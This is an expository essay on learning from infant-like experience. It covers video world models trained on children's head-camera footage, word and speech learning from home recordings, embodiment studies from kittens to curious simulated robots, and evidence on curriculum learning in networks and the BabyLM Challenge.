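| Visible during training | Motion | Depth | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of the first frame, 10% of the second | 61.6% | 94.2% | 0.496 |
| 10% of each frame | 54.2% | 71.8% | 0.479 |
| 55% of each frame | 48.2% | 73.8% | 0.213 |

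The variant that saw 10% of each frame lost the most on depth, but its object score hardly changed. The variant that saw 55% of each frame did much worse at finding objects than the 10% variant, even though it saw more. A network that sees the whole first frame has to match things across time to predict the second. When both frames have gaps, it can make part of the prediction from neighbouring patches in the same frame.

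The scores also depend on how information is extracted from the network. A common way to estimate motion is to take the network's internal description of a patch in one frame and find the most similar description in the other. With that method the standard ZWM scored 52.6% on motion, 87.2% on depth and 0.417 on objects, so the dots and displaced patches account for a good part of its success.

Aw and colleagues conclude that a learner can start with an architecture, a learning rule and a few short programs for asking questions, and get all its content from experience. They see this as evidence against the stronger forms of nativism. They also suggest that evolution could have wired such programs into the brain, since the programs are short enough for a genome to encode.

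A nativist could answer that the programs already contain some of the content. The program that finds objects treats whatever moves together as a single thing, which is very close to the principle of cohesion that Spelke attributes to newborns. People chose that definition of an object, although the network learned from video what moves together in a kitchen or a playroom. Aw and colleagues reply that every method of extracting information from a network includes some instruction of this sort, including the standard methods they compared theirs with. That is true, and the disagreement is narrower than it first appears, because both sides can accept a short built-in rule about objects and differ over whether to call it knowledge.

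### Putting the recordings in order

ZWM acquired its abilities at different speeds. Aw and colleagues measured how much of the training each needed to reach 80% of its eventual improvement. Depth took 4.6% of the training, physical events 8.7%, motion 17.4% and finding objects 69.8%. If the whole run represents 95 days of waking life, these shares come to about 4, 8, 17 and 66 days.

This sequence partly reflects how hard each test is, as the researchers warn, so reading it as a series of developmental stages would be a mistake. The network's depth judgements are calculated from its motion estimates, so it can't really have understood depth before motion. Deciding which of two points is further away just takes a cruder estimate than placing a point within a few pixels. Nobody has yet given children and networks matching tests.

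Their experiment with the order of the data is more informative. Engineers normally shuffle training data because a network trained on examples in sequence tends to overwrite what it learned earlier, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Children experience events in order, so Aw and colleagues cut the single child's recordings into ten-second clips and trained ZWM on them in one pass, in order of the child's age. In three versions of the experiment, they shuffled clips only within five-minute stretches, within half an hour, or within a whole day of recording, which loosely imitates what sleep might do to memories.

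All three versions performed about as well as the shuffled one on every task. This removes one objection to training a machine on a continuous stream of experience, at least for this kind of learning. But putting the clips in order brought no clear benefit, which is weak evidence against the idea that a child's own sequence of experience is especially instructive.

There are two reasons not to generalize far from this result. First, ZWM was learning about events that last a fraction of a second, which fill a nine-month-old's day as much as a toddler's. Understanding the later recordings doesn't depend on having understood the earlier ones, the way reading depends on knowing some words. Second, the recordings start at nine months, so they leave out the early period when a baby sees poorly and can barely move, though a good deal happens then. Technology Networks' *Babies Can Categorize Objects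 in Their Brains Earlier Than Previously Thought* quotes Cliona O'Doherty, who led the brain-scanning study of two-month-olds, as saying that the foundations of visual cognition are already in place by two months.

### The same video with a different objective

V-JEPA 2, a video model from Meta, also learns by predicting hidden parts of a video, but it predicts features it has learned instead of pixels. The released versions, trained on more than a million hours of video, got 96% and 91% on Aw and colleagues' physics test. They had no built-in concept of an object, so a network can learn this much physics from a general objective, given enough video.

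Aw and colleagues then trained a 300-million-parameter V-JEPA 2 on BabyView. It scored 37%, where guessing would get 50%. Its predictions tended to be closer to the starting picture than to the outcome, as if only the hand had moved. The network had still learned something, because its features could be used to sort internet videos into 400 kinds of action with 54% accuracy. The researchers used the default settings, and a version tuned for a small dataset might have done better.

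*Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* reports a similar result for the original V-JEPA. Training it on SAYCam, an older collection of head-camera video from three children, did not significantly improve its performance on the difficult *IntPhys 2* test. Together with ZWM's success, these failures suggest that a child's video contains more than some models can extract. The choice of objective matters most when data is scarce, as one would expect of a useful prior. V-JEPA 2 made up for a less suitable objective with a thousand times as much video.

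### Connecting words to things

Children learn what a ball is called as well as how it moves. In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried to teach a network which words go with which objects, using 61 hours of SAYCam video from one child aged 6 to 25 months. They paired still frames with transcripts of what people were saying at the time. The network learned to represent a frame and an utterance similarly if they occurred together and differently if they didn't.

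To test the network, they gave it a word and four frames from the child's videos. It chose the right frame 61.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. With photographs of objects on a white background, accuracy fell to 34.7%. The researchers concluded that general learning by association is enough for a child to start learning words, without special constraints on what a word can mean. The psycholinguist Evan Kidd, who was not involved in the work, agreed in Science News' *How do babies learn words?* that infants may not need many specialized mechanisms to do this.

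PsyPost's *AI autonomously learns language through the experience of a single child* (2024) points out that the network received text, whereas a baby hears continuous sound and has to find the words in it. This made the network's task easier than a baby's. Its task was harder in other respects, because it saw still frames and could not influence what came next.

In *EgoBabyVLM*, Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test with far more video and got a much worse result. They trained two standard kinds of vision-language model on 863 hours of BabyView video. CLIP+ learns to match pictures with text, much as Vong and colleagues' network did, and LLaVA learns to write captions. The test takes its words from each model's own training data, and each question has two possible answers, so guessing would get 50%. On nouns and adjectives, CLIP+ scored 53.4% and LLaVA 51.2%.

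Lin and colleagues blame the loose connection between what children see and what they hear. A parent who says "we're going to Grandma's later" while the child stares at a spoon teaches the child nothing about spoons. To measure this connection, the researchers used an existing model that rates how well a picture matches a piece of text. They compared its ratings for the real pairs with its ratings for pairs made by shuffling the text among the pictures. If speech tends to describe what is in view, the real pairs should get higher ratings.

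The alignment score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of ratings:

A = H((P + Q)/2) − (H(P) + H(Q))/2

Here P is the distribution of ratings for the real pairs, Q is the distribution for the shuffled ones, and H is entropy, a measure in bits of how unpredictable a rating is. The score is 0 when the two distributions are the same and 1 when they don't overlap at all.

Infant video scored 0.012 and captioned photographs scored 0.916. To get a feel for these numbers, suppose that the only possible ratings were "high" and "low". A score of 0.012 would then mean, for example, that real pairs got a high rating 56.5% of the time and shuffled pairs 43.5%. At 0.916, the figures would be about 99% and 1%. Lin and colleagues trained the same models on four datasets of roughly equal size:

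| Training data | Alignment | CLIP+, words | LLaVA, words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infant head-camera video | 0.012 | 53.4% | 51.2% |
| Adult head-camera video | 0.017 | 50.2% | 48.8% |
| Instructional video | 0.193 | 60.6% | 52.4% |
| Captioned photographs | 0.916 | 68.8% | 59.6% |

The datasets differ in other ways too. Photographers choose what to put in a picture, while a toddler's camera mostly records whatever is in front of it. So the researchers also gave some of the captioned photographs the wrong captions. CLIP+'s overall score, which includes grammar, fell from 66.5% to 61.2% when three quarters of the captions were wrong and to 48.8% when all of them were. Misalignment between words and images therefore does harm, but CLIP+ can tolerate a lot of it. In infant video, either the pairing of words and images must be very close to random, or something else must make learning difficult,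 such as blurred pictures and five-word utterances.

A text network trained only on BabyView's transcripts scored 72.9% on tests of grammar, where guessing would again score 50%, so the language in the recordings was not the problem. The models could not attach the words to the pictures. Lin and colleagues suggest that children do this by following a speaker's gaze and pointing, by connecting speech to events that just happened or are about to happen, and by linking words to actions. If they are right, the models lack a prior about people, an expectation that someone who speaks is usually attending to something and that it is worth finding out what. This remains a hypothesis because the researchers have not yet built a model with such a prior. They have set up a public competition to close the gap without using any other data.

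### Hearing speech one day at a time

Vong and colleagues had set aside the problem of finding words in continuous speech, and a Princeton group took it on. The group's First 1,000 Days project recorded family life in 15 American homes for 12 to 14 hours a day. In *The Richness of Experience*, Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues (2026) trained a separate network for each of eight children in the project, using the speech around that child, day by day in the order it occurred.

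Each network has two main parts. One turns every 20 milliseconds of sound into one of 512 units, which initially have no meaning. The other learns to predict the next unit from those before it. Sequences that become reliably predictable count as learned words. After two simulated years, the network for a child the researchers call Coral had developed units specific to 38 of the 39 English speech sounds, though its training included no information about these categories.

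Coral's home supplied about 10 million words a year, but the network still needed to go through the recordings more than once. It learned words properly only when each day ended with replay, which trained it again on a selection of speech from earlier days, favoring recent ones. It learned poorly with one to five exposures a day in total. About 25 to 30 were enough, and more added little. Raviv and colleagues compare this replay to the replay of memories in sleeping brains.

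Replay may not be doing quite what that comparison suggests. The number of times the network adjusts its weights is

S = H × X × U

where H is the hours of speech so far, X is the number of exposures and U is the number of updates per hour. The researchers aimed for about 100,000 updates by the time a child understood 50 words. If that took 1,000 hours of speech and 25 exposures, U would be 4. With a single exposure and the same U, the network would have made only 4,000 updates. So unless they raised U to compensate, the network without replay had far less practice, and might have failed for that reason even if it forgot nothing.

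This may also help to explain why ZWM worked with a single ordered pass when the speech networks didn't. A more obvious difference is that things move in nearly every second of a child's video, while most words are rare. A network that forgets one rolling ball will get another example, but the word "giraffe" may not come up again for weeks. Consistent with this, Coral's network learned none of the 649 words on a standard checklist when it got a tenth of each day's speech, and only 80 of them when it got 30%.

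The networks' vocabularies grew at almost the same rate as the children's, with an average timing error of 22 days. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers chose the amount of replay that gave the best match for each child. They also set the network's word learning to speed up at the age when that child knew about half the words on the checklist, so some of the agreement was built in. In addition, the network's "words" are familiar sequences of sound with no meaning attached, while the parents reported which words their child understood.

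The sound was also cleaner than anything a baby hears. Raviv and colleagues had software transcribe the recordings and read the transcripts aloud in synthetic voices, which removed the television, the echoes and people talking over one another. Their result shows that the *sequence* of speech in an ordinary home holds enough information for a network to find sounds and many words, given plenty of repetition. It leaves open whether a network could do the same with the noise left in.

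### Raising chicks to order

All of these experiments compare a network with children whose early experience nobody controlled. Chicks allow a stricter comparison, because researchers can control everything a chick sees from the moment it hatches. In 2023 Lalit Pandey, Samantha Wood and Justin Wood raised chicks in chambers where the only object was displayed on a screen. They built a copy of the chambers in a video game engine, moved a simulated chick around inside, and trained networks on the images it would have seen.

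The networks were vision transformers, the same general type as ZWM, and they learned by treating images that came close together in time as views of the same thing. Like the chicks, they learned to recognize the object from angles they had not seen before. They did this with the same small amount of data as the chicks, although engineers often describe these networks as needing far more data than animals do. A very general prior, that what is in view now is probably what was in view a moment ago, was enough.

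In 2024 Justin Wood, Tomer Ullman, Spelke and others raised some chicks in a virtual world where no object ever passed behind another, and the chicks still passed tests of object permanence. They raised other chicks in a world where an object that went out of sight always reappeared in the wrong place. After seeing thousands of these events and no normal ones, these chicks still behaved as though hidden objects stay where they went. The researchers concluded that chicks develop object permanence before they hatch and that contrary experience doesn't remove it.

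This is better evidence for innate knowledge than the looking-time experiments with babies, but it comes from chicks, which have to keep track of their mother almost as soon as they can walk. Human babies are carried, so they have more time to learn.

The chicks show that object permanence can be built in, but not that a machine's designer has to build it in. ZWM would fail a test of permanence simply because it has no memory from one moment to the next, and no amount of video could teach it to keep track of a hidden object without one. Aw and colleagues plan to add memory, which is a much more general prior than the belief that hidden objects persist. If a ZWM with memory then learned permanence from one child's 132 hours of video, a designer would have little reason to build in that belief, even if evolution built it into chicks.

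## What a body adds to learning

The networks trained on video from babies' head cameras could not influence which images came next. A baby's own movements change what it sees, hears and feels, and supporters of embodied AI think this makes a large difference to learning. They use "embodiment" to mean at least five different things, and an agent can have some of these without the others.

### Five meanings of embodiment

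Sensory grounding means that a learner's concepts connect to sight, touch, hearing and other senses, not only to words. Smith and Gasser, in *The Development of Embodied Cognition* (2005), give the example of handling an apple. Its look and feel change at the same moments, so each sense can help train the other. No single sense seems to be essential, since blind children develop comparable concepts of space from touch, sound and movement.

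A learner that controls its input can decide what to sense next, for instance by turning its head or going into another room. A learner that can intervene can also change something in the world and see what happens. A baby who looks round at a cup is controlling its input, and one who pushes the cup off the table is also intervening.

A body's shape can reduce how much a controller has to do. Engineers have built walking machines whose legs swing like a pair of linked pendulums, so the mechanics produce the alternating steps without a program to time them. A living body also has needs, such as food and avoiding injury, that make some outcomes better for it than others. *NeuroAI and Beyond* suggests that signals for pain and pleasure could give machines a basis for artificial emotions, which would guide their reasoning.

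The table shows whether two kinds of artificial agent have each of these. A simulated body moves in a virtual world with its own physics. A software agent is a program, often built on a language model, that can open web pages, edit files and run commands.

| Meaning of embodiment | Simulated body | Software agent |
|---|---|---|
| Sensory grounding | Yes, for the senses that the simulator computes | Partly: it may get images and sound, but not weight or touch |
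| Control over input | Yes | Yes: it chooses which page or file to open |
| Power to intervene | Yes, inside the simulation | Yes, on files, programs and websites |
| Particular bodily shape | Yes, whatever shape the designer gives it | No, though its set of tools also limits what it can do |
| Needs | Only if the designer adds them | Only if the designer adds them |

An agent with a simulated body can learn only the physics that the simulator's programmers put in. If wet glass is no more slippery than dry glass in the simulator, the agent cannot learn from practice there that real glass is more slippery when wet.

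*NeuroAI and Beyond* defines an embodied system as a physical, biological or simulated system that receives input through sensors, acts on its surroundings, keeps an identity over time, and has a body that interacts with the physics of its world. A software agent has no such body, so it doesn't count as embodied, even though it controls much of its input and can carry out experiments.

### What acting can show that watching cannot

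A toy with a lever and a bell could be built in two ways. In the first, the lever works the bell, so the bell rings whenever the lever is down, and the lever drops by itself about half the time. In the second, the lever has no effect on the bell. A hidden motor runs half the time, and while it runs it pulls the lever down and rings the bell.

| How often the bell rings | Lever works the bell | Hidden motor works both |
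|---|---|---|
| Someone sees the lever down | 100% | 100% |
| Someone sees the lever up | 0% | 0% |
| Someone presses the lever down | 100% | 50% |
| Someone holds the lever up | 0% | 50% |

The first two rows are the same for both toys, so a baby who only watches can't tell which toy it has, however long it watches. Pressing the lever cuts the link between the lever and the motor, so the bell in the second toy then rings only if the motor happens to be running. Statisticians write P(B | A) for the chance of B when they see A, and P(B | do(A)) for the chance of B when they make A happen. If A is the lever being down and B is the bell ringing, P(B | A) is 1 for both toys, but P(B | do(A)) is 1 for the first and ½ for the second.

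The baby needs only a few presses to tell which toy it probably has. If it starts with no idea and leaves enough time between presses for the motor to start or stop, the second toy's bell has a (½)⁵, or 1 in 32, chance of ringing on all of the first five presses. If the bell does ring all five times, the odds are 32 to 1 that the lever works it. If the bell stays silent after any press, the lever doesn't work it. The odds would stay at 1 to 1 if the baby only watched, even after a million observations.

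The baby gets the same evidence from watching its sister press the lever as from pressing it itself, on two conditions. It has to notice that her hand moved the lever, and her timing must not depend on the motor. If she presses only when she hears the motor humming, the bell will ring every time, and the baby will learn nothing about which toy it is.

Records of other people's interventions are plentiful. Head-camera video often shows hands moving things, and text includes recipes, repair manuals and reports of drug trials. The example therefore shows only that somebody has to intervene, which is a much weaker claim than that the learner itself must. A learner that can act still has an advantage, because it can run the particular test it needs, while a watcher depends on someone else having run that test and recorded the result.

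### The kitten carousel

The best-known experiment on the subject tested the effect of an animal's control over what it sees. In 1963 Richard Held and Alan Hein raised kittens in the dark and put them in pairs into a lighted carousel for three hours a day. One kitten walked around while a mechanism passed its movements on to the other, which rode in a small carrier, so both saw much the same things. The rider could move its legs, but this didn't move the carrier.

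Held and Hein then tested the kittens on a visual cliff, a sheet of glass with a surface just beneath it on one side and what looked like a long drop on the other. The kittens that had walked avoided the drop, while the riders showed no sign of telling the two sides apart. Held and Hein concluded that animals must produce their own movements to learn to guide themselves by sight.

A follow-up from Held's group addressed the possibility that riding simply made kittens timid. Bermejo, Hüg and Di Paolo (2020), in *Rediscovering Richard Held*, describe how the researchers let each kitten see with one eye while it walked and with the other while the apparatus carried it. Each kitten later passed the cliff test when using the first eye but failed when using the other. A timid kitten would have failed with both. However, the kittens might still have paid less attention while riding.

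Other laboratories had trouble repeating the kitten result, and the main objection became that the riders might not have been paying attention. Richard Walk and colleagues, who thought the riders might just have been bored, kept some kittens from walking but let them watch toy cars race around a track. Others could start their own go-cart by raising their heads against a switch. Both groups passed the cliff test, while kittens that got the same light but nothing interesting to look at did not. This is strong evidence that kittens can learn about depth without walking, but weaker evidence that they can do so without any control over what they see. As Bermejo and colleagues point out, the kittens watching the cars moved their heads a great deal, and each movement changes how near and far things line up.

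Held also studied people, and his results suggest that control alone isn't always enough for learning. Volunteers who walked around wearing prisms that shifted everything sideways learned to correct for the shift. Those whom an experimenter pushed in a wheelchair didn't, and neither did those who drove the wheelchair themselves, although they decided where to go. Held's group concluded that people have to practise with the same movement they will later need, which in this case was walking. If so, what a learner gains from controlling its input depends partly on the body it controls. Other researchers did find adaptation after passive movement, and the field came to agree roughly that moving oneself helps but isn't essential.

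When a mouse is running along a virtual corridor and the picture suddenly freezes, cells in its visual cortex normally respond to the mismatch between movement and picture. In *Visuomotor coupling shapes a sensorimotor circuit in mouse Cortex*, Attinger (2017) reared mice in virtual reality with either a normal or a random relation between the two. *NMDA receptors in visual cortex are necessary for normal visuomotor integration* reports that mice that have never experienced the normal relation lack the mismatch response, and that they acquire it after their first exposure. Running probably teaches the mouse to predict how its steps will change the view, which amounts to a small world model.

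Froese and Ortiz-Garin (2020), in *Where Is the Action in Perception?*, find a flaw in this kind of study. When experimenters disconnect an animal's movements from what it sees, they remove its control and also disrupt the regular relation between movement and sight, so either change could cause the impairment. A fair test would give two learners the same movements and sensations, but let only one decide how to move.

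Froese and Ortiz-Garin tested this with 35 pairs of blindfolded people. Each pair held two devices, fixed to a single sliding bar, that turned the distance to an object into vibration. One person moved the bar, the other let it carry their hand, and both judged which of two objects was wider. The researchers found no evidence that controlling the movement made a difference. But the participants were adults with long experience of space, and several admitted to using strategies that had little to do with perceiving it. Passive volunteers also differ from one another in ways that experimenters can't see. *Rediscovering Richard Held* recounts that in a similar study by two of its authors, one passive participant had been practically asleep and another had followed every movement of his arm.

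### Six lessons from babies

Held was studying one ability at a time. Smith and Gasser, a psychologist and a computer scientist, wanted to know what all of infancy could teach people who build machines. They drew six lessons:

1. Use several senses at once, so that they can train one another.
2. Develop step by step, starting with limited abilities.
3. Live in a physical world, and let it do some of the remembering and organizing.
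4. Explore without a fixed goal, because play turns up new problems as well as new solutions.
5. Learn among more capable partners, who guide and support the learning.
6. Learn a language, which makes more abstract distinctions possible.

The first four are about having a body, but the fifth and sixth could also apply to a program that only exchanges text. Some of the evidence for the first comes from an experiment with transparent boxes. Nine-month-olds are worse at getting a toy out of a clear box with an opening on one side than out of an opaque one, because they reach straight for the toy and hit the wall. Titzer, Thelen and Smith gave eight-month-olds either clear or opaque buckets to play with at home. A month later, the babies who had played with clear buckets quickly found the opening in the clear box, and the others still failed. Touch had apparently taught them what a solid but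 invisible surface looks like. The experiment didn't include babies who only watched a parent handle a clear bucket, so it can't show that touch was necessary.

Piaget discovered that babies of eight to ten months who have found a toy several times under one lid, A, will reach for A again a few seconds after watching the experimenter hide the toy under another lid, B. Babies stop making this mistake at about the time they begin to move around by themselves. When researchers put younger babies in wheeled walkers, so that they could get around months early, those babies also stopped making the mistake earlier. This is better evidence that moving around helps than the coincidence of ages, because the researchers changed when the babies could move. But a walker gives a baby control over its input, new things to touch and perhaps more conversation, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects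 of these.

Babies also practice an enormous amount. *Embodied and Embedded Learning*, a later review, argues that babies unintentionally create an ideal curriculum for themselves by trying so many different things, and that their actions prompt caregivers to respond at the right moment.

### Rewarding curiosity

To make a machine explore like this, engineers give it an intrinsic reward, which depends on its own learning instead of on success at a task. The simplest version rewards surprise, measured as the error in the machine's predictions. That has an obvious weakness. A robot rewarded for surprise could sit in front of a television showing static, which it will never learn to predict. A better version rewards learning progress:

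curiosity reward = earlier prediction error − recent prediction error

Suppose a robot is rewarded for reducing its prediction error. Its error falls from 0.6 to 0.4 while it rolls a ball, stays at 0.9 while it watches static, and stays at 0.05 while it opens a familiar drawer. Rolling the ball gives a reward of 0.2, and the other two activities give none. Once the robot can predict the ball well, that reward disappears and something harder becomes more attractive. *Self-organization of early vocal development in infants and machines* reports that such rewards lead a system from easy skills to harder ones without anyone setting the order. The first physical robot to use them was a Sony AIBO, a robotic dog, which explored a playroom. It had a good deal of help, though. According to *Curiosity driven reinforcement learning for motion planning on humanoids*, it chose among ready-made behaviours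 and picked 30% of its actions at random.

In July 2026, Tinker, Doya and Tani of the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology published *Curiosity-driven development of action and language in robots through self-exploration*, a test of whether curiosity helps a robot learn what words mean. They simulated robots resembling small truck cranes, each with two driven wheels, a jointed arm, touch sensors and a 16-by-16-pixel camera. The robots received commands such as "push left the red pillar", built from six verbs, six colours and five shapes. They practised 60 of the 180 possible commands, and the researchers used the other 120 to test whether they could combine familiar words in new ways. Whenever a robot achieved any of the possible goals, even by accident, a second voice told it which one.

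At each step the robot's reward was

reward = r + η·D(q‖p) + α·H

Here r is the reward for carrying out the command. The middle term is curiosity. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(q‖p), to measure how much the robot's expectations change between p, before it senses the result of an action, and q, afterwards. H measures how random the robot's movements are, and including it keeps the robot trying new ones. The numbers η and α set the weight of each term.

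The robot's expectations are bell curves over many internal variables, but the measure is easier to see in a yes-or-no case. If the robot gives a pole a 50% chance of falling over when pushed, and the pole falls, the divergence is log₂(1/0.5) = 1 bit. It would be only 0.07 bits if the robot had given the fall a 95% chance, and 4.3 bits at 5%. Training adjusts the robot's predictions to make the divergence smaller and its behaviour to find outcomes where it is larger, so an outcome stops producing a reward once the robot can predict it.

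After 60,000 rounds of practice, robots without curiosity carried out 41% of the commands they had never practised, and fully curious robots carried out 85.1%. Robots scored in between if they were curious about sight, touch and their own joints but not about the second voice, which names a goal whenever the robot happens to achieve it. OIST's *Curious robots mimic how children can learn to understand language* reports that, halfway through training, the curious robots kept knocking things over although no command required it. Because of the second voice, this sort of play can also teach words.

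The gap of 44 points exaggerates what curiosity contributed. The robots without curiosity reached 80.8% when Tinker and colleagues trained them for twice as long. Curiosity roughly halved the practice needed, which supports the efficiency claim, but the robots could learn nearly as much without it. Vocabulary size had an equally striking effect. With four verbs, four colours and three shapes, curious robots that practised a third of the commands succeeded at only 29% of the rest. With so few combinations, a robot can apparently get through practice by memorizing whole commands.

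In another experiment, they created exceptions by swapping the meanings of two commands. The robot had to approach the green pole when told to watch the magenta pillar, and watch the magenta pillar when told to approach the green pole. In nine of the ten robots, success on these two commands rose, fell and rose again, and the final scores ranged from 5% to 90%. When the commands had their normal meanings, all ten robots improved steadily. English-speaking children go through a similar U-shaped sequence with irregular verbs, first saying "went", then "goed", then "went" again. In both cases the learner seems to memorize the exception, then apply a new rule too widely, and finally learn where it doesn't apply.

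The resemblance is interesting, but it isn't evidence for embodiment, because David Rumelhart and James McClelland got the same pattern in 1986 from a network that learned past tenses and had no body. The main experiment also didn't compare robots with learners that had no body. All the robots had the same body, and they differed in what the reward encouraged them to do with it.

Curiosity can also work without limbs. *Curiosity shapes brain-like architectures and functions* (Bownds, 2026) reproduces the abstract of a study by Poli and colleagues, who first measured how 275 infants aged 8 to 15 months explore. They then gave similar curiosity to neural networks with physical limits like those of a brain. The networks controlled their input as a software agent can, by choosing which of 20 mental tasks to practise. The researchers report that curiosity and the physical limits together were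 enough to produce several features of brains and thinking.

### A simulated baby that grows

The Okinawa robot's body never changed, and it looked nothing like a child's. MIMo v2, the growing simulated infant, lets researchers study what body shape contributes to learning. It has two eyes, senses of balance and joint position, and touch sensors all over its skin, more densely packed on the hands. Experimenters choose its age at the start of a run, and the software adjusts its body and eyesight to match.

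To blur the picture as a young infant's eyes would, López and colleagues treat an image as a mixture of stripes of different widths, and multiply the contrast of each by

sensitivity = 1 − f/a if f is less than a, and 0 otherwise

where f is the number of stripes in one degree of the field of view, and a is the finest detail that a child of that age can see. If a is 2, a pattern with one stripe per degree keeps half its contrast, and a pattern with two disappears. If a rises to 10, the first keeps 90% and the second 80%. The software can also give the centre of the view more detail than the edges, as human eyes do.

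With these controls, an experimenter could give the same learning program different bodies and see what changes. One copy might start with a newborn's blurred sight and weak muscles, and another with the body of a two-year-old. Smith and Gasser asked in 2005 whether a baby that could look, reach and walk from the beginning would end up just as intelligent, which nobody can test with children.

A simulated infant could make Held and Hein's comparison much cleaner. Researchers could record everything one MIMo senses and does, then feed the record to an identical network that controls nothing. The second network couldn't make extra head movements or fall asleep. If it learned less, the difference would have to come from its lack of control over the body.

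The tests so far have been much simpler. Besides the reaching task with delayed nerve signals, López and colleagues checked whether MIMo could lift its head and a leg while lying on its back. It did both at a younger age than real babies do, but the experimenters had switched its muscles on at full strength, whereas a baby has to learn how to use them. MIMo v2 includes a tool that generates random rooms full of toys, and its developers are using MIMo v2 to model crawling and self-touch. They are also adding hearing and pain. The simulation still has no other people in it, so it can't yet test what babies learn from their parents.

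## Whether the order of experience matters

MIMo's eyesight and muscles improve on a timetable copied from real infants. Machine learning researchers have argued since the 1990s about whether such timetables help a learner. They call a deliberate order of training experience a curriculum. The evidence on whether curricula help is more mixed than the comparison with school suggests.

### What a curriculum can change

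A teacher can sort the data by difficulty, as schools do when they teach addition before algebra. *What Kind of Language is Easy to Language-Model Under Curriculum Learning?* (2026) uses a simple version of this, in which networks learn artificial languages from three-word sentences, then four-word ones, and so on up to eight. Each stage also repeats some sentences of every earlier length so that the network doesn't forget them. In the third stage, for example, 5% of the sentences have three words, 5% have four and 90% have five.

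An engineer can also leave the data alone and limit the learner instead. The engineer can let a network remember only the last few words at first and lengthen its memory later, or show it blurred pictures that gradually become sharp. Unlike sorting data, these limits don't require anyone to judge what is easy, which is why some researchers suspect that a baby's weak memory and poor eyesight are useful.

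A curriculum can make learning faster without changing the final result. Suppose one network learns to name birds from sorted photographs and another from shuffled ones. The first reaches 90% accuracy in 10 days and the second in 20, but both finish at 95%. The curriculum has saved time, which supports the efficiency claim. If the shuffled network never gets past 70%, or if both reach 95% but make different mistakes, the order has changed the final result. The shaping claim requires a lasting difference of this kind, in abilities or values. An experimenter who stops both networks on day 10 can't tell whether the shuffled one would eventually catch up.

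### Elman's small start

In a 1993 experiment by the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman, the order of experience seemed to decide whether a neural network learned at all. The network received sentences from a small artificial language one word at a time and was trained to predict the next word. Its only memory was a copy of its internal state, which it fed back in with each new word. To predict the plural verb "run" in "dogs who boy chases run", it had to retain the information that "dogs" was plural while processing the singular noun and verb in between.

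Elman's network failed to learn the grammar when he trained it on the whole language from the start. It succeeded when he started over with 10,000 simple sentences, then raised the share containing relative clauses, such as "who boy chases", in steps of 25 percentage points until every sentence had one. It also succeeded when he gave it the full language from the start but wiped its memory after every third or fourth word at first, and less often in later stages. The short memory kept the network from picking up the structure of long sentences until it had learned about nouns and verbs. Elman suggested that children's limited memory might help them in the same way.

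Douglas Rohde and David Plaut reported in 1999 that they couldn't find this advantage in similar networks. Networks trained on the full language from the beginning did at least as well. Rohde and Plaut also made their languages more like English by restricting which nouns could go with which verbs, so that a word's meaning gave clues to the structure of the sentence. The more of these restrictions they added, the greater the disadvantage of starting simple.

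Their explanation was that a recurrent network already starts small. It can't use information from many words ago until it has learned to keep it in memory, so it learns short-range patterns first, whatever text it is trained on. They suspected that Elman's network had failed for technical reasons, such as random starting weights too close to zero. His experiment shows that a curriculum can help a network learn when it otherwise fails. But other networks learned such languages without a curriculum, so his experiment is poor evidence that learners in general need to start with simple input.

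### When easy examples help

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues named curriculum learning in 2009. In one of their experiments, a network sorted pictures into rectangles, ellipses and triangles. It did best when it spent the first half of training on only squares, circles and equilateral triangles. Bengio and colleagues compared this to solving a blurred version of a problem first. The loss can have many valleys, and a learner that goes downhill from a random starting point may get stuck in a shallow one. Easy examples may smooth out the small valleys and lead the learner towards a deep one.

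A curriculum often changes the size of the training set as well as the order, though. If training begins with the easiest tenth of the pictures and gradually adds the rest, the network starts with a smaller set in which each picture is repeated more often. Xiaoxia Wu, Ethan Dyer and Behnam Neyshabur separated these effects in 2021 by comparing thousands of orderings of standard image collections. These included easy-first, hard-first and a "random curriculum", in which the set grew in the same way but the pictures were added in random order.

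With clean data and plenty of training time, curricula helped only marginally. The random curriculum did as well as the others or better, so sorting examples by difficulty added no benefit beyond that of enlarging the dataset during training.

Easy-first order did help when training time was short or many labels were wrong. Mislabelled examples, such as a photograph of a cat labelled "dog", are hard to learn, so a curriculum that postpones hard examples also postpones most of the mistakes. When training is short, it matters more that each step uses something the network can already learn from. Neither explanation involves building later skills on earlier ones, which is what people usually mean when they compare a curriculum to school.

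### Curricula for small language models

The BabyLM Challenge is a yearly competition to train a language model on about as much language as a child encounters, with a limit of 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. If a child's order of learning helps language models anywhere, it would probably help here. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) reports that 13 of the 31 teams in the first round tried some kind of curriculum. They sorted sentences by length, grammatical complexity, word frequency or how poorly another model predicted them. Some gradually enlarged the vocabulary or made the training task harder.

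Most of these attempts brought no consistent improvement. The organizers gave one team an award for a negative result because it had tested many kinds of curriculum with careful controls. A few curricula helped a little, and one of the winning systems, Contextualizer, trained on one source of text at a time. But it also made 40 versions of each piece of text by combining it with different neighbours, so the order was only part of what it changed. These results fit those of an earlier paper, *Curriculum learning for language modeling* (Campos, 2021), which tested several linguistic orderings and found no compelling evidence for any of them.

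*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that curricula were still the most popular approach, and that the best results again came mainly from new architectures and training objectives. GPT-BERT, one of the baseline models the organizers supplied, does have something like Elman's growing memory. It reads passages of 128 tokens for the first 60% of its training, 256 for the next 20% and 512 for the rest. It scored well, but it differs from ordinary models in many other ways, so its scores are little evidence that the schedule helps.

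Training a language model on language in the order a child hears it may fail to help partly because that language changes less with age than one might expect. *Do Syntactic Categories Help in Developmentally Motivated Curriculum Learning for Language Models?* (2025) found no strong differences in syntax between recordings of children of different ages, so sorting the recordings by age hardly sorts them by grammatical difficulty. Some curricula helped models predict how people read, but most of the improvement came from leaving out noisy data.

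People may also misjudge what is hard for a network to learn. *Influence-driven Curriculum Learning for Pre-training on Limited Data* (2025) instead orders examples by how much each one affects the model's predictions. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (2026) concludes that orders based on the model itself can affect learning substantially, while orders that people design don't consistently help. It adds that model-based orders may have little to do with how children learn.

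They don't always start with easy material, either. In 2025 the winner on language tasks in the 10-million-word track hid the words its model was currently worst at predicting, to train it more on them. The winner scored 58.3, and the organizers' best model scored 57.3.

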